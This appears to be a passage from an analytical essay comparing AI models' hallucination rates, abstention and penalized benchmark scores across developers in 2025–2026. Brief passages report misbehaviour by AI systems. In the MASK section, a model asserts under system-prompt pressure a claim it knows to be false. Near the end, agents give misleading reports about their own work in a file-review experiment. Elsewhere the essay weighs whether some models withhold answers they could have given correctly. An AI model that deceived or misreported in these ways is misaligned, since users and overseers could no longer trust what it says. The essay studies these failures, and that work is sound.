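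Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Right and wrong answers therefore increased by about the same amount, so which model ranks higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Mythos 5.1 has the higher accuracy, but Mythos 5 would be clearly ahead with a penalty of L = 3.

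The net score also misses some kinds of dishonesty, because a penalty for wrong answers addresses errors that come from a lack of knowledge. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent Claude models. When a system prompt steered it toward the claim, it would write that the moon landing was faked, even though it identified this as false in its reasoning.

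The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a section on honesty, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists in the alignment chapter. The September card also put its net score, which penalizes wrong answers, in the alignment chapter. It put HLE, whose leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, with the capability results, so a reader who goes straight to those results can miss the net score.

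The Opus 4.6 card calls honesty "a core training objective" and says that Anthropic wants its models to acknowledge uncertainty. The September card adds that post-training aims for behavior in line with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. These are stated aims, and the honesty sections don't describe the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention.

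### Do developers cite penalized scores only when they look good?

Anthropic has disclosed unfavorable results, which is fairly reassuring. It reported that a higher effort setting lowered Opus 4.6's net score and that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor.

The choice of penalty can still flatter a model. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for net score and accuracy but only 15th for non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*. At L = 1, a model that knows a lot can give many wrong answers and still score well. A net score therefore favors a company with very knowledgeable models more than a tougher penalty would, and the best protection against this is to report right and wrong answers separately.

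When Google announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it led with the model's 72.1% score on SimpleQA Verified, which it presented as progress in factual accuracy. In the Nature case study, the same model got 71% of the original SimpleQA questions right and had a net score of 43, the highest of the four models tested, so it got about 28% wrong and abstained on only about 1%. Because a penalized score would also have made the model look good, habit and comparability with rivals' figures explain Google's choice better than a wish to hide a bad result. Still, readers didn't learn from the headline score that the model almost never abstained.

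When xAI released Grok 4.1, also in November 2025, it led its discussion of factuality with error rates. It said it had focused on reducing factual hallucinations in post-training, and that the error rate on a sample of users' information-seeking questions had fallen from about 12% for an earlier fast model to about 4%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from abstaining.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5, disclosed few details of how it trained the model, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The article leads with GLM-5's score of 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points ahead of the previous best open-weights model, Kimi K2.5. The Index at the time gave 6.25% of its weight to avoiding hallucination, so a difference of 48 percentage points in hallucination rate would by itself produce a three-point lead. A developer can therefore benefit from a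 penalized score without mentioning it, and readers can't tell from the composite score whether it did.

| Developer and document | Main evidence on factual errors | Degrees reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card (August 2025) | Right, wrong and abstained on SimpleQA | Separate counts; training statement, for impossible tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | Error rates on conversations that users flagged | None in its hallucination section |
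| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card (February 2026) | Correct rate and net score on factual questions | Separate counts, by subtraction; net score; an aim for training |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026) | Net score and all three outcomes on AA-Omniscience | Separate counts; net score; an aim for training |
| Google, Gemini 3 announcement (November 2025) | Score on SimpleQA Verified | None in its headline results |
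| xAI, Grok 4.1 announcement (November 2025) | Error rates on users' questions | An aim for training |

The table has no entry for a penalty stated in the question. Kalai and colleagues considered this the new part of the proposal, and it would be easy to try because it adds only one sentence to each question.

### The commercial objection

Developers may have a good business reason not to make their models admit uncertainty more often. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's remedy would drive away ChatGPT's users. If the chatbot answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, Xing wrote, people used to confident answers would soon leave. Xing added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which would be expensive for a service with so many users.

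The objection is strongest when users can't see the errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong one does harm worth D, and the user notices a share d of the wrong ones. An unnoticed error feels just like a right answer, so the average wrong answer feels as if it were worth

(1 − d) − dD

This is positive whenever d < 1/(1 + D). If D = 3, users will on average be pleased with wrong answers as long as they notice fewer than a quarter of them. A company guided by user satisfaction would have its model answer everything, even though users would be better off if it abstained below 75% confidence. A more honest competitor would look less useful and lose customers.

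Some evidence suggests that people respond less favorably to expressions of uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the human preference data that developers use in post-training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. Xing reports a similar result from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. Both results concern immediate reactions, and neither shows that people stop using a chatbot because it sometimes abstains.

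In an experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, which a company might well fear, but they also got more of the questions right.

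The 30% figure is also a poor guide to everyday use. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. A model that abstains on half of them should abstain on far fewer ordinary questions, and a web search can settle many of those. A model that abstains can also continue the conversation. According to Kalai and colleagues, the Model Spec treats asking for clarification or indicating uncertainty as better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

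Businesses may want more caution than consumers do. Harvey found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer, which fits the formula above because lawyers check their sources and so notice more errors. Xing also accepts that the extra computation can pay for itself where mistakes are expensive. The objection is therefore strongest for free consumer chatbots, whose users often have no easy way to check an answer. OpenAI's collection of flagged conversations shows that some of these users do catch mistakes, but it can't show how many mistakes go unnoticed.

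The amount of computation needed depends on the method. The answer-twice check in the Nature study triples the number of model calls, which would be a serious expense at ChatGPT's scale. Kalai and colleagues reply, correctly, that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a well-calibrated model may be unable to identify which of its answers to withhold.

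Training is a better solution, because a model that has learned when to abstain can do so in a single response, and "I don't know" is usually shorter than a made-up answer. Some extra computation may still be worthwhile. Anthropic found that extended thinking improved results on factual questions across model sizes, but the higher effort setting worsened Opus 4.6's net score.

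## Whether models released afterwards guess less

Some later models guess much less. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate of Google's leading models fell from about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon a year later. OpenAI's rate rose for most of that time, then fell from 92% to 51% with a single release. Anthropic's rate has risen since April 2026.

If penalized scoring caused the falls, they should have come after developers had such a score to compete on, and they should be larger at developers that report one. Models should also guess less on tests without a penalty, since a change seen only on AA-Omniscience might just reflect preparation for that test. Finally, developers should have said that they changed their training in response, though there is little evidence of that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all described training aims that would reduce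 guessing, but they don't credit a benchmark's scoring rule in any of the statements covered in the previous section.

### The record by developer

A model's net score n equals a − h(1 − a), where a is its accuracy and h is its hallucination rate, so any two of these figures give the third. Values marked ≈ in the table were missing from the published figures and are calculated from this formula, as is the number of questions each model got wrong. The last column gives right answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined, leaving out partly right replies.

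Most of the figures come from an early 2026 edition of Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, and those for Claude 4.1 Opus come from their launch paper. The figures for later models come from Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the two Fable models in September, and its version 1.1 leaderboard includes Gemini 4 Carbon.

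| Model (reasoning setting) | Released | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38% | 54% | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 41% | 49% | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 38% | 32% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | December 2025 | 44% | 45% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% |
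| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Mid-2026 | – | – | 92% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | – | – | 51% | – |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | 39% | 53% | 87% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 56% | 40% | 91% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), version 1.1 | Autumn 2026 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | ≈93% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
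| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 36% | 31% | ≈49% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | February 2026 | 46% | 33% | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | April 2026 | ≈46% | ≈20% | 36% | ≈70% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 74% |

Google's record is the most striking. Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost the same share of questions right as Gemini 3 Pro and nearly halved the wrong answers. Carbon then cut them to about 5 in 100, on a version of the benchmark that lowered most models' scores. (A November news report put Carbon's rate at 4.2%. The leaderboard's 11% is the figure that fits the definition used here. The leaderboard also lists a 4% rate, but that belongs to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.)

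OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guessed much less than GPT-5, but the company's next several flagship models guessed more again, until Astra brought the rate back down. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher than Sol's. With both changes, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol.

xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in the early 2026 edition. By late April, the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues listed two versions of Grok 4.20 with the lowest rates of any model, 22% and 17%. Neither had one of the top three net scores, so both scored at most 20. The version with the 17% rate therefore answered at most about 32% of questions correctly, compared with 41% for Grok 4. Per 100 questions, that version gave at least 20 fewer wrong answers than Grok 4, but also at least 9 fewer right ones.

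Anthropic's rates make its models look worse than they are. Fable 5.1 guessed on 73% of the questions it did not answer correctly, up from 61% for Opus 4.6. But it answered far more questions correctly, so the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 33% to 24%.

Small differences in the table mean little, because published rates for the same model have shifted by around 10 points over time, although Jackson and colleagues found that repeating a test barely changed a model's net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a rate of 55% for Fable 5 at launch, and by September it was 64%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5, but a later leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues listed an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a rate of 62%.

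Fable 5's launch figures imply that it got about 61% of the questions right and 21% wrong. The September figures are 65% and 22%. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the rate rose mainly because some replies that had counted as partly right or unattempted now counted as right, which left fewer responses in the denominator. The change of grader in August could have caused this. Whatever the cause, a difference of less than about 10 points between editions is weak evidence that a newer model behaves differently.

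### Did guessing fall after the new scores arrived?

OpenAI's researchers released their preprint in September 2025. AA-Omniscience followed in November and began to count toward the Intelligence Index in January 2026. The early 2026 leaderboard lists several models released around or after January, along with their predecessors. The table compares eight such pairs and gives the changes in points per 100 questions.

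| Older model → newer model | Hallucination rate | Change in right answers | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 90% → 34% | −2 | −39 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash → its February 2026 update (Xiaomi) | 91% → 48% | −5 | −30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 91% → 50% | −1 | −18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking → Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 72% → 65% | +4 | −8 |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 89% → 89% | +8 | −8 |
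| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 60% → 61% | +1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex → GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 73% → 87% | +11 | −1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 → MiniMax-M2.5 (MiniMax) | 67% → 89% | +6 | +13 |

Three of the eight rates fell by more than 40 points, far more than remeasurement could explain. Xiaomi's case is especially suggestive because the company was updating an existing model. But two rates rose by more than 10 points in the same period, so a penalized score on a prominent index evidently did not affect every developer the same way.

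Guessing less raised Index scores substantially. At the weights then in use, GLM-5's lower rate raised its score by about 3.5 points relative to GLM-4.7, while its small loss of accuracy lowered it by less than 0.2. About half of GLM-5's three-point lead over Kimi K2.5 came from AA-Omniscience, even though Kimi K2.5 was more accurate. In September, Astra's lower rate accounted for about 2 of the 6 points it gained over Sol. Without those 2 points, it would not have tied with Fable 5.1 at the top of the Index.

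This shows that developers had something to gain, but not that they acted for that reason. Some of the changes also came too early for the new scores to have caused them. GPT-5 mini, for example, came out in August 2025, before the preprint and before AA-Omniscience existed. The gap between it and o4-mini on SimpleQA, described in the first section, also appears on AA-Omniscience. With high reasoning effort, o4-mini had a rate of 80% and GPT-5 mini 54%, though their accuracy was within a point of each other.

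However, OpenAI could have acted on the idea before the preprint came out. Nature received the article on July 1, so some OpenAI researchers had worked out the argument before GPT-5's release. Outsiders can't tell whether their work influenced GPT-5's training or whether both came from the same concern about hallucinations.

Anthropic's models also guessed relatively little before the AA-Omniscience ranking existed, so the ranking can't have been the reason. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first ranking, and two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, had rates of 39% and 29% with reasoning. The early 2026 leaderboard gives Claude 4.1 Opus a rate of 0%, but its launch scores rule that out, and the figure probably reflects missing data.

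The trend in guessing before the reform was also mixed. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a rate of 38%, and o3, released five months later, had 87%. The rise fits the training experiments in which a binary reward nearly eliminated abstention, since o3 is a reasoning model and developers train those heavily with reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did train o3 that way, Astra's 51% is a partial return to the rate of GPT-4o, a much older and less knowledgeable model.

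OpenAI's record after the preprint is the hardest to describe as steady reform. GPT-5.1 came out two months later and guessed much less, but the rate went back to 80% with GPT-5.2, and it was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for Sol. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had yet recorded and attributed most of the model's 14-point gain in net score over GPT-5.4 to knowledge. OpenAI could evidently make a model that guessed less, but for most of a year its newer flagships guessed more, despite its researchers' public advice.

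It is still possible that developers were slow to respond to the preprint. New training methods take months to reach a flagship model, and Astra came out almost exactly a year after the preprint. But GPT-5.1 weakens that explanation, because it shows the delay wasn't due to a lack of ability.

### Do developers that report penalized scores guess less?

Guessing rates fell most for Google's models, although Google led its announcement of Gemini 3 Pro with accuracy. Of the developers discussed in the previous section, Anthropic reports a net score most consistently, so its rates should have fallen most if reporting such a score reduced guessing. They fell sharply once, with Opus 4.7, and then rose again with the Fable models.

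But the hallucination rate may be the wrong way to judge a company that aims for a high net score. Answering raises the expected net score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so such a company has no reason to withhold answers that are 60% likely to be right. Compared with Fable 5, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis notes that these changes cancel out in the net score.

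This would be expected if Anthropic had tuned the model for a one-point penalty, but a single comparison can't establish that it did. Fable 5.1 probably also knows things that Fable 5 didn't, so some of its extra right answers may have come from knowledge rather than guessing. In that case, more than half of its extra guesses may have been wrong.

Anthropic's net score rose from 5 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 43 for Fable 5.1 on the last leaderboard for the original questions by Jackson and colleagues. Google's rose more over a similar period, from −14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 54 for Carbon, although the last figure is from the newer questions. Much of the gain at both companies came from answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model's leading net score of 13 at launch mainly reflected high accuracy. Its accuracy was 14 points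 higher than that of the previously most accurate model.

The four large developers have very different histories, and there is no sign among them that reporting a penalized score is associated with less guessing. A developer can also train for a score it never reports, so its publications are an imperfect guide to its incentives.

### Better judgment or more refusals?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more questions, including ones it could have answered correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, the small model with the 1% rate, comes close to refusing every question.

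Refusing at random would cut right and wrong answers in the same proportion. To reduce its wrong answers from 40% of questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22% by refusing at random, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to withhold 44% of its answers, and its accuracy would have fallen from 56% to about 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 55%, so the newer model was withholding mostly wrong answers and was much better at selecting which ones to withhold.

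The other large drops in wrong answers in early 2026 pass the same test. GLM-5 gave 39 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GLM-4.7 and 2 fewer right ones. If the two models knew the same facts, about 6% of the answers GLM-5 withheld would have been right. For Xiaomi's update, the figure is about 14%. Answering raises the expected net score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and both figures are far below that. Claude Opus 4.7 also cut its wrong answers by about 40%, and GPT-6 Astra by about 50%, without losing accuracy.

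These comparisons could hide some needless abstention. If a new model can answer more questions correctly, that gain can offset the right answers it loses by abstaining too often. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been able to answer 5% more of the questions than Gemini 3 Pro but abstained on almost all of those additional questions.

Carbon's results raise this possibility most clearly. About 93% of its answers are right, so it may be declining to answer many questions on which it is 60% or 70% sure. Each of those blanks lowers its net score by a fraction of a point on average, though leaving them blank would help its score if wrong answers carried a heavier penalty. The table gives scores per 100 questions on version 1.1.

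| | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈59 | ≈5 | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so about a third of its extra answers are right. It leads on accuracy but trails when each wrong answer loses more than about half a point. Carbon scores higher than a model that never answers, even when one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

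The lowest rate isn't necessarily the best result. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but its net score is outside the leaderboard's top three, the lowest of which is 46. Its accuracy can therefore be at most about 48%. Carbon gives at least 10 more right answers per 100 questions and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones, so about four in five of its extra answers are right. Either Argon is able to answer far fewer questions correctly than Carbon, or it doesn't give many answers that would be worth giving.

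To separate these explanations directly, testers could ask a model for its best guess each time it abstains, as Zong and colleagues did in their prompting experiments. If 5% of Argon's withheld guesses were correct, it would be right to abstain under almost any penalty. If 70% were correct, it would be too cautious for the net score, but not for a penalty of three points. AA-Omniscience doesn't collect these guesses, so its published results can't show how often a model withholds a correct answer.

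### Do models guess less on other tests?

AA-Omniscience's prompt asks models to be careful, so the benchmark measures how they behave under an instruction that most users don't give. Grok 4's results in the Nature study suggest that a low rate under those conditions doesn't guarantee caution in an ordinary conversation.

OpenAI's internal hallucination test gives some evidence about ordinary use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, a fall of about two thirds. Astra's rate also fell on AA-Omniscience, though its 51% there isn't comparable with the 4.2% because the two tests measure different things. Astra also did much better than Sol on the tests in the previous section that check whether a model admits that a search tool is missing or that it didn't run coding checks. Preparing for a single factual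 benchmark probably wouldn't improve all of these results.

The size of the improvement on the internal test is uncertain. For a few hours after launch, OpenAI's announcement gave the rates as 9.4% and 2%, then the company restored the original figures. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, which is a lot relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticized the system card, noted that the card doesn't give the number of test items. Astra does much better than Sol in both sets of figures, but the test counts only errors, so it doesn't measure how many useful answers Astra withheld.

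xAI's results don't line up as well. The company reported a large drop in Grok 4.1's error rate on users' questions, but on AA-Omniscience the related model Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 72% with reasoning, compared with 66% for Grok 4 Fast. It gave about 3 more right answers per 100 questions and 3 more wrong ones. The models and the questions differ, so this isn't a contradiction, but a company's success in reducing errors on its users' questions may not carry over to obscure facts. The reverse could be true as well.

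Humanity's Last Exam records models' confidence but doesn't rank them by it, so developers gain no rank by improving calibration. Calibration error was above 70% for most early models and is now 20% for the second-place model and 51% for the third. Higher accuracy alone could explain the drop to 51%, since a model that claimed about 97% confidence in every answer and got 46% right would have roughly that error. The drop to 20%, however, does suggest that the second-place model has become better at recognizing its errors.

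Questions about things that don't exist are a stricter test of caution, because a model can't do well on them by knowing more facts. On the harder version of Anthropic's test with invented theories, Claude Mythos Preview's honesty rate was only 4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. The test has two limitations: it mainly measures consistency, and Anthropic, which created it, has an incentive to look good when it reports the results at a model's release.

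Agents' reports on their own work give little sign that models generally admit what they don't know. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review experiment, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Sol each gave misleading reports in more than a third of runs. These rates are high for models released well after the call for reform, though the experiment included no older models for comparison.

Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained when the Nature team asked it the SimpleQA questions with no instruction about guessing. The most useful missing test would be to ask Carbon, Astra and Fable 5.1 the same questions, also without an instruction. This would show whether newer models have become more cautious by default or only better at following a request for caution.

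### Other explanations for the changes

How much a model reasons before it answers can change the rate as much as a new release does. These figures are also from the early 2026 leaderboard.

| | Little or no reasoning | Middle setting | Highest setting listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | – | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 42% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | – | 91% |
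| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | – | 61% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6 abstain more often when they didn't know the answer, but GPT-5.2 guessed most at its highest setting, xhigh. Comparing one model at high with another at xhigh could therefore exaggerate how much the models themselves changed. This difference in settings explains part of the rise in guessing from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. At medium, GPT-5.2 had the same accuracy as GPT-5.1 at high, 38%, and its guessing rate was 61%, compared with 80% at xhigh. That put it 10 points above GPT-5.1 at medium and 29 points above at xhigh. Artificial Analysis tested both Sol and Astra at max, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

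The changes to the questions in version 1.1 can't explain Carbon's low rate either. Removing a question that a model gets right doesn't change its rate, because right answers don't enter the calculation. Repaired and added questions could change the rate, but Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, and its rate moved only from 73% to about 69%. Carbon's rate is 39 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. One model's results don't prove that the changes affected all models equally, but it is hard to believe that they alone caused a gap that large.

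Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its safety filters flag them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company counted the replies as Fable 5's, so the scores blend the two models. This could matter a lot, because only about 39% of questions went without a correct answer at launch, and 55% of those got a wrong answer rather than an abstention. The figure for Fable 5 alone would have been about 41% if Opus 4.8 had got all its questions wrong, and about 72% if it had abstained on all of them. The real effect was probably much smaller, since Opus 4.8 must have got some of them right.

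Vals AI, another testing company, handled the same problem by publishing two sets of scores, one that included the replies from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Leaving the refused questions out would be better for measuring guessing, because a safety refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

General progress in AI is a weaker explanation for the drop in guessing than it might seem. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5.5, for example, was far more accurate than GPT-5.1 but guessed on a much larger share of the questions it couldn't answer. Drops as large as Google's and Z.ai's probably required a deliberate change in training or in how the model decides whether to answer.

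Developers could have made that change for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Lawyers prefer documents without hallucinations, as Harvey found, and businesses that build products on a model have to deal with its mistakes. A false statement about a real person could also lead to a lawsuit. These pressures grew as more companies depended on AI, in the same months that penalized scores spread. The dates alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the scores contributed to the change.

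Differences between developers offer slight evidence about why guessing changed. Customer demand and legal risk affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, and would hardly explain why GPT-5.2 guessed so much more than GPT-5.1 a month or so later. The Index gave Z.ai and Xiaomi a more specific reason to cut guessing in early 2026, when guessing less counted most heavily in its scores and could raise a model's ranking with little loss of accuracy. But guessing increased at MiniMax, which faced the same Index. To show that the scoring rule was the cause, a developer would have to disclose that it chose a training reward or a version of a model because of a penalized score.
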